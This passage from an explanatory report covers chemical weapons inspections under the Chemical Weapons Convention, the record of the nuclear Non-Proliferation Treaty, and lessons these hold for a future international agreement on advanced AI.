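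Companies worry that inspectors will see trade secrets, such as a recipe or a customer list. Under "managed access", a company can hide things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons by putting away papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It can also let inspectors choose a few buildings or filing cabinets at random instead of opening them all. The company must still show that it is complying, and the British government warns firms that using these measures routinely will arouse suspicion.

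The inspectors next check the declaration against the company's records, including production logs, invoices and stocktakes. They calculate a mass balance for the phosgene, comparing what the factory made and bought with what it used, sold, lost and still has. This resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant, but the test is much looser. Production could be off by thousands of tonnes and still match a declared range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

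Precision matters less here because the inspectors' particular aim is to verify that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals at the site. Finding missing phosgene is not their main purpose. They can take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, though factory staff normally draw the samples while inspectors watch. The samples are analysed on site where possible. Sending one from a Schedule 3 plant to an outside laboratory requires the government's consent.

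Inspectors seldom take samples. The treaty calls for sampling at Schedule 2 sites and only permits it at Schedule 3 sites, yet the OPCW planned and carried out only six sampling missions in 2025. Because these tests check for scheduled chemicals, they could also miss a new agent banned only by the general purpose criterion.

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team gives the company and the government a preliminary report. Small discrepancies, such as a wrong address or number of plants, are common, and the company corrects them in its next declaration. A more serious error, such as an undeclared plant, becomes an "issue requiring further attention". If missing records or blocked access stop the team from ruling out Schedule 1 production, it records an "uncertainty", which is very rare and casts doubt on the whole country's compliance. The OPCW's Director-General must then ask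 the government to clarify, and inform the Executive Council if the doubt remains.

### How often inspectors come

Roughly 5,000 sites worldwide are subject to inspection. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025, in 39 countries, and the same number in 2024. At that rate an average site would be inspected once every 25 years, but the OPCW visits some sites more often than others. In Britain, inspectors return to Schedule 2 sites every three or four years, while the government says it cannot predict how often they will visit a Schedule 3 site.

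The treaty also limits the inspection burden on countries with large chemical industries. Each year, a country can receive a combined total of no more than 20 inspections of its Schedule 3 and other chemical production sites, or three plus 5% of the sites it has declared in those two categories, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 can receive only 20, so each site would be inspected, on average, at most once every 50 years.

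The OPCW's industry inspections take little effort compared with nuclear safeguards. The OPCW (2025) counted 2,223 inspector-days for all its industry inspections in 2024, about a working year for ten people. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a single large plutonium plant would need 45 inspectors. Most chemical plants are far less dangerous than a plutonium plant, so lighter inspection is partly sensible. But it also means that a factory secretly making weapons could go decades without a routine visit, and would have days to prepare for one.

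In 2014 the members set a target of 241 industry inspections a year, and they cut the number during the Covid-19 pandemic. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March 2026 its Director-General warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. Late payments by members had forced the OPCW to use up its working reserve in October 2025.

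### National authorities, laboratories and secrecy

The OPCW depends on governments to tell it which factories exist. Britain's national authority contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect this information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). British law requires companies, universities and individuals to supply the information and admit inspectors. It also requires a licence to make or hold certain very toxic chemicals.

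By November 2025, 131 members had comprehensive laws to carry out the treaty, while 62 had only partial ones or none. In a country without such a law, a company may have no legal duty to declare anything. Governments can also be late with their own declarations. The OPCW (2025) reported that of the 88 that declared relevant facilities or activities for 2023, 68 did so on time.

When samples do leave a site, at least two OPCW-approved laboratories must analyse them. The inspected country may keep a portion of each sample, which makes it harder for either side to dispute the result later. Laboratories take proficiency tests. In a first trial for biological toxins, which ended in March 2025, 23 of the 28 participating laboratories got the top score.

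Inspection reports are confidential. The OPCW restricts commercially sensitive information to staff who need it, and in Britain unauthorised disclosure is a crime. Before inspectors leave a British factory, officials check that they have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking only what the company has agreed to release. The OPCW is similarly discreet about governments. Its public reports name seven of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons stockpiles and call the eighth "a State Party" at that country's request.

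These confidentiality rules make inspections easier for companies to accept, but they limit what outsiders can check. Other members can obtain a list of declared sites but do not routinely see inspection reports, so they have to trust the OPCW's account.

### Destruction and investigations of alleged use

Industry inspections would achieve little if governments could keep old stockpiles. A country with chemical weapons must declare them and the factories that made them. Inspectors check the inventory and then verify that the weapons and factories are destroyed or, for some factories, converted to peaceful use. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Inspectors can still visit a converted factory more than ten years after its conversion, and they visited two in Libya in 2024.

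A member can request an investigation of suspected chemical weapons use under either of two articles. Under Article IX, which deals with suspected violations, inspectors investigate whether a member has used chemical weapons, while under Article X, which deals with help for countries under attack, they do not have to identify who was responsible (International Peace Institute, 2017). A government can also request a technical assistance visit, as Ukraine has done, to identify a chemical without a full investigation.

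The OPCW's staff cannot open any of these investigations on their own initiative. In 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania used Article IX to ask Sudan to explain reports of chemical attacks in its civil war. The Director-General monitored the allegations but said in March 2026 that he had not received a sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but a challenge inspection under Article IX can also cover undeclared ones, even on a military base. *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the full procedure.

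The accusing government sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. It must identify the site, name the rule the other country may have broken and supply the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General passes the request to the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The Council has 41 seats, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If neither country has a seat, the inspection goes ahead as long as at least 11 members don't vote against it. By contrast, a special inspection by the IAEA depends on the host's consent.

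Getting inside may still take days. The accused country can dispute the boundary of the site, and a timetable on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site limits how long it can delay:

- It has up to 36 hours after the inspectors land to bring them to the edge of an undeclared site.
- Talks about the boundary can continue there for another 72 hours.
- It must therefore let them inside within 108 hours of landing, which is five days after the shortest permitted notice.
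- The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the country agrees.

A government could use those five days to remove evidence, so the treaty requires it to start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can log traffic and check vehicles as they leave, though not people or their private cars. They can also take air, soil and wipe samples just outside the boundary. But with 12 hours' notice and another 12 before recording must start, a government could have a full day to move evidence out unobserved, though traces of chemical work would be harder to remove than the chemicals themselves.

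Inside the site, managed access protects military as well as commercial secrets. The country must allow the greatest access it can, subject to any constitutional limits on searches, and must offer other evidence about whatever it keeps closed. It may also restrict laboratory analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, which could prevent inspectors from finding an unscheduled agent even in a challenge inspection.

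The United States has accused other members of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but none of these disputes led to a request for an inspection. The procedure gives an accuser several reasons to hesitate. Supplying the evidence could expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the material was already gone, their report would help the accused country. The Council would then consider whether the accuser had abused its right and whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. The accused country could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites.

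Members also have milder options. Article IX urges them to try consultation first whenever possible, and a member can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another government, which must provide it within ten days. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance, which let it confirm the poison's identity without demanding entry to a Russian site.

The longer members go without a challenge inspection, the more hostile the first request will seem. Some officials and analysts have feared that the power to request one would lose its credibility and its deterrent effect. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, and Britain and several other members have staged practice ones. A government thinking of cheating still has to allow for inspectors arriving at short notice, but it knows that no member has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years.

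## Did the nuclear regime limit the spread of nuclear weapons?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than most forecasters in the 1960s expected. The NPT probably contributed to this. Nobody knows how much, because many of its members had little interest in a bomb when they joined, and because alliances, sanctions and export controls also worked against proliferation. One member, North Korea, broke the rules, left the treaty and built a bomb.

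### Forecasts and outcomes

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said that without a treaty banning nuclear tests, there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. He added that a US president in the 1970s might have to deal with 15, 20 or even 25 nuclear-armed countries.

A month earlier, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a more cautious secret memorandum, which named eight countries that might build a bomb within a decade. Kennedy left out McNamara's ratings of their motivation, which were high for China, moderate to high for Israel, and low or unclear for most of the others.

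*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of forecasts by US intelligence agencies and outside experts. Most of the forecasts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, though the earliest one below underestimated it.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, August 1949 | A Soviet bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953 | The Soviet Union tested one five days later |
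| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could each build a few plutonium bombs within five years | France and China had tested by 1964 and India tested in 1974; the other nine never built one |
| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight new nuclear powers within a decade | China and Israel within the decade, India and South Africa later; Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s | Six to eight by 1980, depending on how one counts India and South Africa |
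| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Up to 32 potential nuclear states by 1995 | Eight had weapons in 1995 |
| CIA, December 1975 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to build nuclear explosives | Pakistan and South Africa built them; the other eight did not |

The forecasters were fairly good at naming candidates. Yusuf found that every country that eventually built a bomb had been on a list of suspects. Their usual mistake was to assume that a country able to build one would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it had the physical ability. Even then this was doubtful. Two years later Beaton and a co-author, John Maddox, judged that Canada had been capable since 1957 and was hostile to the idea. (They also cited India and Israel as examples of restraint.)

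The gap between forecast and outcome is a poor measure of the NPT's effect, because the forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without it. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty and describing what might follow if he failed to get one. US intelligence had also stopped worrying about most rich countries by January 1966, more than two years before governments signed the NPT. In an estimate that month, analysts dropped every developed country from their list of likeliest candidates and judged that only India was in a position to build a bomb over the next several years.

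### The countries that turned back

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that have at least explored building nuclear weapons. Of these, 14 went no further, 7 started a programme but never got a weapon, and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. One of those 10, South Africa, later gave its weapons up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil after 1991, but Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) leaves them out because they never had operational control.

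Many more countries could have built a bomb than did. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries had the capacity at some point between 1939 and 2012. (The match with Bleek's figure is a coincidence, since he counted interest and they counted capacity.)

South Africa built six nuclear weapons while it was outside the NPT. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, decided to dismantle them. The country joined the treaty in 1991, and in 1993 he revealed that the weapons had existed. He said the threat had receded because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending. Some historians suspect that the white minority government also did not want to leave the weapons to its successor. Joining the treaty helped end the country's isolation, but this was at most a secondary reason to disarm. The treaty was more useful afterwards, when IAEA inspectors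 could check that South Africa had accounted for its bomb material.

Libya, by contrast, was a member that cheated. It bought enrichment equipment from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, and safeguards did not expose the purchases. In December 2003 Libya admitted to the programme and renounced it. This followed years of sanctions, months of secret talks with American and British officials, and the invasion of Iraq, and analysts still disagree about which mattered most. The IAEA then checked that Libya was complying again. In 2011 Libyan rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi with the help of NATO air strikes, and North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had tricked Libya into disarming.

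### Did the treaty restrain its members?

Sceptics argue that the treaty mostly attracted countries that had already decided against the bomb, which scholars call "screening" as opposed to "constraining". A government with no nuclear ambitions gives up nothing by signing, and it gains help with civilian technology. If most members are like that, they would have stayed non-nuclear without the treaty, and their compliance is not evidence that it works.

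The statistical evidence is divided. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of 13 quantitative studies associated the treaty with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

According to the article, the most advanced attempt to deal with screening is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated each country's likelihood of ratifying the treaty in each year, based on its circumstances. They then paired members in a given year with very similar non-members and compared how often the two groups sought nuclear weapons. The estimated chance that a country would pursue them in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, about one-sixth as high.

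This result depends on how well the matching worked. Governments hide plans to build a bomb, so two countries can look alike in the data when only one has such plans. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But so few countries have built nuclear weapons that recoding a handful of cases, for example by changing the year a secret programme began, can change the results of studies like this one. The method could also understate the wider regime's effect, because it compares members with non-members and so misses anything that restrained both, such as export controls that made a bomb harder for everyone to build.

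CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* concludes that the treaty probably restrained some states, largely by producing information. Inspections make secret work riskier and help other governments judge when to apply pressure. Kaplow (2015) argues that even agreements that screen their members without constraining them can affect events, because which ones a country joins reveals something about its intentions. On this view, when a country accepts ordinary safeguards but refuses an Additional Protocol, its neighbours learn something about its intentions, even if the protocol would not have stopped it from cheating.

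### Allies, exporters and norms

American protection is the main rival explanation. As early as 1960, US intelligence thought European countries would forgo the bomb as long as they could trust American security guarantees. But Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany's pursuit of nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969, concludes that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. The United States later put similar pressure on South Korea, which relied on American troops. Guarantees can even give an ally a reason to look interested in a bomb. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) notes that Italy and Japan used their nuclear efforts partly as bargaining leverage.

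Alliances explain the nuclear restraint of West Germany and Japan better than that of Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral. The effect of alliances is also hard to separate from the treaty's, because the United States and the Soviet Union bribed and threatened some of their clients into signing it. If a country ratified under American pressure and then stayed non-nuclear, a statistical study could attribute its restraint to the treaty when the pressure was the cause. But the treaty has lasted more than 30 years since the Cold War, and France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined in that period, so superpower pressure cannot fully explain why countries join and stay.

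The cost and difficulty of building a bomb did more to delay countries than to stop them. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built one with modest means, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk on the lessons for AI. Outside help was often decisive. Yusuf counts foreign assistance as a major factor in the spread of nuclear weapons, and some of it came from official programmes. Under "Atoms for Peace", which began in 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology, which accelerated the spread of plants that could also produce bomb material.

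Exporting countries tightened their rules after India tested what it called a "peaceful" nuclear explosive in 1974. They agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set guidelines for sensitive exports. Only three more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since then: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. The timing fits the view that supply controls worked, but the United States also renewed its promises to allies after India's test, and the treaty's membership had grown from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. Khan's network later showed that a determined buyer could get round the controls.

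Asterisk suggests that a shared norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or sanctions. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a 1967 treaty that keeps their region free of nuclear weapons. Such zones let a government reassure its neighbours that it is not seeking a bomb, so they have less reason to seek one themselves. But a norm is very hard to measure. Governments that don't want nuclear weapons have good reason to call them illegitimate, so some of the norm's apparent effect may be screening again.

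The main causes of nuclear restraint seem to have varied by country: alliance pressure in West Germany, a receding threat and domestic change in South Africa, and sanctions and diplomacy in Libya. Robert Einhorn, an arms control specialist writing in Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, lists the treaty, the norm against proliferation, export controls, monitoring and the threat of sanctions together. Grouping them is probably right, even though it makes it impossible to say what any one of them would have achieved alone.

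### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying it with power reactors. It then took more than six years to bring a safeguards agreement into force, although the treaty allows 18 months.

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. They also wanted to see two sites that appeared to hold waste from this work, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, even after the agency's Board demanded access. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

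Under a deal with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let IAEA inspectors monitor them. In return it was to get fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bomb material. The deal lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the fuel shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December.

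On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

Inspectors did better in North Korea than they had in Iraq. Within months of the first inspections, samples from a declared plant exposed a false statement about a quantity of plutonium far too small for a bomb. But other governments had more than ten years' warning and still did not prevent North Korea's first nuclear test. The treaty and the 1994 deal may deserve credit for some delay, since the test came nearly 21 years after North Korea joined the treaty.

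CSIS maintains that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea fits this claim only narrowly, because American intelligence agencies estimated in the 1990s that it might have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before the freeze, while it was still a member. The treaty also lets a member build enrichment and reprocessing plants for peaceful purposes, come close to a weapon, and then give notice that it is leaving. North Korea is the only country to have left, but other members could do the same.

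### The treaty in 2026

The NPT's members came close to agreeing on a final document at their 2026 review conference, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The talks ended on 22 May without agreement, apparently because the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

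Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and he thinks future conferences should not focus on such disputes. This makes the record look a little less bleak, because the conferences work by consensus and one government can block a document that everyone else accepts. The outcome therefore reflects the worst dispute among the members rather than their average support for the treaty.

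But agreement on this document would have achieved little. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls it "very modest" because it mainly reaffirmed earlier decisions, and says that members support the treaty strongly in words but weakly in action. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war, but also the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious disarmament talks.

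The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead however many weapons it could carry. The two countries could now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). President Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to the limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. His administration says it wants a wider agreement that includes China, whose arsenal has roughly doubled since 2020. Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists concerned with arms control, reports that all the nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons and some are adding to them.

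These developments strengthen the old complaint that non-nuclear members accepted binding duties and inspections, while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith. Argentina's diplomats once described the NPT as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Some members see the patchy progress on disarmament as bad faith, according to Scheinman (2021), while others think the major powers cut their arsenals when relations among them allow it.

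The second reading has some historical support. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them, and the United States and Russia now have roughly a fifth as many. But most of those cuts are decades old, and now that New START has ended, no agreement limits the nuclear powers' arsenals.

Scheinman notes that members also disagree about whether the complaint over the failure to disarm leads to more nuclear weapons elsewhere. No country has yet left the treaty for that reason, and North Korea blamed American hostility when it announced its withdrawal. Resentment may do more damage by making members unwilling to accept stricter inspections. Brewer and colleagues also worry that American allies are losing confidence in US protection, which is one of the best-supported explanations for why so few states have nuclear weapons.

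### Lessons for AI from a disputed record

The nuclear record shows that countries do not always build a powerful technology when they can, but it does not show that a treaty stopped them. Asterisk draws the first lesson for AI, while noting that AI has widespread civilian uses and promises enormous benefits. Most governments decided that a bomb was not worth building, and they could give it up without giving up nuclear electricity. A government that renounced advanced AI might lose much more, because the same system could write software, speed up research and help attack a computer network. The share of countries that turned back from the bomb is therefore not a good estimate of the share that would turn back from AI.

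If alliances and pressure did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, copying the NPT's text would leave out an important part of what made the treaty effective. West Germany could do without its own bomb partly because American weapons protected it. An AI agreement would need to give countries a similar reason to feel safe without their own frontier systems, perhaps guaranteed access to an ally's models or help defending against AI-enabled attacks. Such promises would depend on the ally's reliability, as nuclear guarantees do.

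Screening matters even more for AI, because only a few countries can currently train the most capable models. Well over a hundred governments with no prospect of building such a system could sign an agreement, and their signatures would be almost no evidence of whether it worked. A better test would be whether any government or company that was able and willing to build a prohibited system stopped because of the agreement. Researchers could judge this more easily if they had a record of what the leading developers were planning before the agreement took effect. They mostly lacked such records for secret nuclear programmes.

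Asterisk also finds it encouraging that weak nuclear rules grew stronger over about three decades, after shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. This is a good argument against rejecting a first AI agreement just because it has gaps. But neither shock caused a catastrophe, and building a bomb usually took a country years, which left time to strengthen the rules. AI developers release markedly more capable models several times a year, so an agreement that needed 30 years to mature would spend most of that time governing systems that did not exist when it was written.

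## Did the Chemical Weapons Convention end chemical weapons?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has had one success that is much easier to measure than anything the NPT achieved. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had admitted to having, while inspectors watched. But some governments still have chemical weapons, and some still use them. Syria joined the treaty, hid part of its programme and kept gassing civilians. OPCW inspectors said from 2014 that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they found the hidden weapons only after its government fell.

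### Destroying the declared stockpiles

On 7 July 2023, workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, the last munition in the American stockpile. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1997, according to the OPCW (2023). Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of this. Albania, India, Iraq, Libya and Syria had declared smaller stockpiles, as had a country that the OPCW does not name, which analysts widely believe to be South Korea.

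Destroying the weapons took far longer than the treaty allowed. Members had until 29 April 2007, ten years after the treaty entered into force. The United States obtained a five-year extension and missed that deadline too, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. Russia also finished late, in 2017.

The American stockpile was about 30,500 US tons in 1986, according to the CDC, the US public health agency that reviewed the destruction plans. Defence officials once expected to destroy it within a few years for about $1.4 billion. The final cost was close to $42 billion, 30 times as much, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2023). Armies had not designed these munitions to be taken apart, and dismantling a rocket that contains both explosives and nerve agent is very dangerous. People living near the depots also fought the army's plans to burn the chemicals, and the army had to develop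 other methods for the last sites.

Russia and Iran cited the missed deadlines to question American commitment to the treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* notes. But inspectors were working at the American plants throughout, so other members could see that the United States was slow rather than cheating.

The treaty was not the only reason countries destroyed their chemical weapons. In November 1985, about seven years before the CWC opened for signature, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy its chemical weapons because the stockpile was deteriorating. In 1989, Washington and Moscow agreed in principle to destroy their stockpiles. Both might have destroyed most of these weapons without the treaty, though perhaps even more slowly. The treaty's influence is clearer in India, which denied having chemical weapons until the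 treaty required it to declare them in 1997.

The 72,304 tonnes also exclude some chemical weapons. Four countries, including North Korea, remain outside the treaty, and nobody inspects whatever chemical weapons they have. In 2017, assassins killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with the nerve agent VX at an airport in Malaysia. Japan is still clearing up chemical munitions that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. By October 2025, recovery teams had dug up 170,762 items, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of 133,659 of them.

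### What Syria declared and what it kept

Caves and Carus (2022) note in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* that no member was known to have used chemical weapons in the treaty's first 15 years. Syria ended that record, though it was not yet a member on 21 August 2013, when rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes. Under pressure from Washington and Moscow, Syria agreed to join the treaty and hand over its weapons, as Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* recounts.

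Syria's membership took effect on 14 October 2013. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025), an article on a website about Arab politics. It also declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the chemicals out of the country in 2014, during a civil war, and other governments destroyed them. Inspectors eventually verified that all 27 production facilities Syria had declared were destroyed.

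They did not believe this was everything. An OPCW team began examining Syria's declaration in 2014 and has since identified 26 problems with it. By May 2026, Syria had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved "large quantities" of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had been unable to verify, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

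Meanwhile the attacks continued. Syrian forces used sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing around 90 people, and chlorine against Douma a year later. The United States responded to both with air strikes. OPCW investigators attributed several attacks to Syria's armed forces, although the government never admitted to any.

To prove that Syria was hiding weapons, inspectors had to find either the weapons or records of their production. Assad's government decided which papers to hand over, and the war made much of the country too dangerous to visit. Inspectors could get some evidence from the attack sites. Syria stabilised its sarin with hexamine, a common industrial chemical, which the Syrian Network for Human Rights describes as a technical signature linking government forces to the attacks on Ghouta and the town of Ltamenah. The hexamine pointed to who had made the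 sarin, but inspectors could not use it to find where the government kept the rest.

Even a complete and honest declaration in 2013 would have left Syria with chlorine, which it could legally keep to treat drinking water.

Another member could have demanded a challenge inspection of Syria, but none did. An accuser would have had to pick the right site, and the OPCW now suspects that chemical weapons work may have taken place at more than 100 locations besides the 26 that Syria declared.

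The OPCW also could not force Syria to comply. In 2018, its members set up a team to identify who was behind the attacks, and Syria refused to let the team in. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities it had used for three attacks in March 2017, along with any weapons it still had. Syria declared neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights in the organisation.

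### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Israel soon bombed what its foreign minister called Syria's "residual chemical weapons capabilities" to keep them from extremists, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). The new government invited the OPCW in. The OPCW's Director-General travelled to Damascus in February 2025 with a member of the team that Assad had kept out for almost seven years.

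The search was slow even with Syria's cooperation. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 sites. Samples they took from corroded, buried barrels contained traces of two chemical warfare agents. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026, the OPCW had to withdraw its staff for several weeks because of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

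That May, a team searched undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria. It found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, by the Syrian Network for Human Rights' count, along with sarin ingredients, mixing equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type that had hit Ghouta. Some of the bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026).

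Syria corrected its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had confirmed destroyed since 2014. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the bombs belonged to the treaty's third category of weapons, which covers unfilled munitions and related equipment, so they were empty. Nobody has yet said publicly where the large quantities of agent that worried the OPCW are, or whether they still exist.

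The OPCW may never get a complete account of Syria's chemical weapons. Syria's foreign minister said in October 2026 that his government had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, but that landmines, damaged sites and records the old government had hidden or destroyed were hindering the work, according to Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026). Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect Syria's declaration ever to be completely accurate.

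However, the delegate of Russia, which had been Assad's ally, told the Security Council in September that the OPCW had dragged out the case for more than ten years for political reasons, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that a search supported by Syria's new government found bombs and rockets that Assad's government had failed to declare.

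Nanar Hawach, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told Arab News that ten years of sanctions and strikes had failed to bring these weapons into the open, and that "a change of government did". He thinks the new leaders cooperate because they want sanctions relief. He is right about the weapons found in 2026. But in 2013 the threat of air strikes persuaded Assad to give up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and none of his later attacks killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. The treaty probably saved lives in Syria, even though Assad's government violated the treaty until it fell.

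Something similar had already happened in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government declared its chemical weapons in 2004. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities found undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent. In both countries, inspectors could account for the weapons the government had declared, but the rest came to light only after the government fell.

### Novichok in England and tear gas in Ukraine

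In March 2018, about five months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, a nerve agent attack in Salisbury targeted Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

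Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents in secret, and Russia had never declared them. An inspectorate built to find arsenals has little chance of finding the few grams that an assassin needs. In November 2019, the members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 as part of the first change they had ever made to the Schedules. Less than a year later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok-type agent, which the OPCW found was not on the list. It was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, and OPCW laboratories identified it.

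The chemical at issue in Ukraine is tear gas, which police forces use every day. The Convention bans it in warfare partly because soldiers who are gassed cannot tell whether the gas is lethal and may retaliate with chemical weapons. Ukraine asked the OPCW three times to identify chemicals from the front line. In reports published between November 2024 and June 2025, two laboratories working separately found the tear gas CS in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected. The OPCW confirmed that the chain of custody was unbroken.

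These reports do not identify who used the gas, because Ukraine had asked only what the gas was. In May 2024, the United States had accused Russia of chemical attacks and imposed sanctions, according to FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a collection of commentary from a hawkish Washington think tank. Russia has also made accusations, and in July 2025 it asked the OPCW for help over what it said were plans to use chemical weapons in Ukraine.

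The OPCW does not regularly inspect riot control agents, so it cannot trace a grenade on the battlefield back to a police or army store. The drafters accepted this gap for chemicals that seemed relatively harmless. Many of the allegations that Russia and Ukraine now send to the OPCW involve those chemicals.

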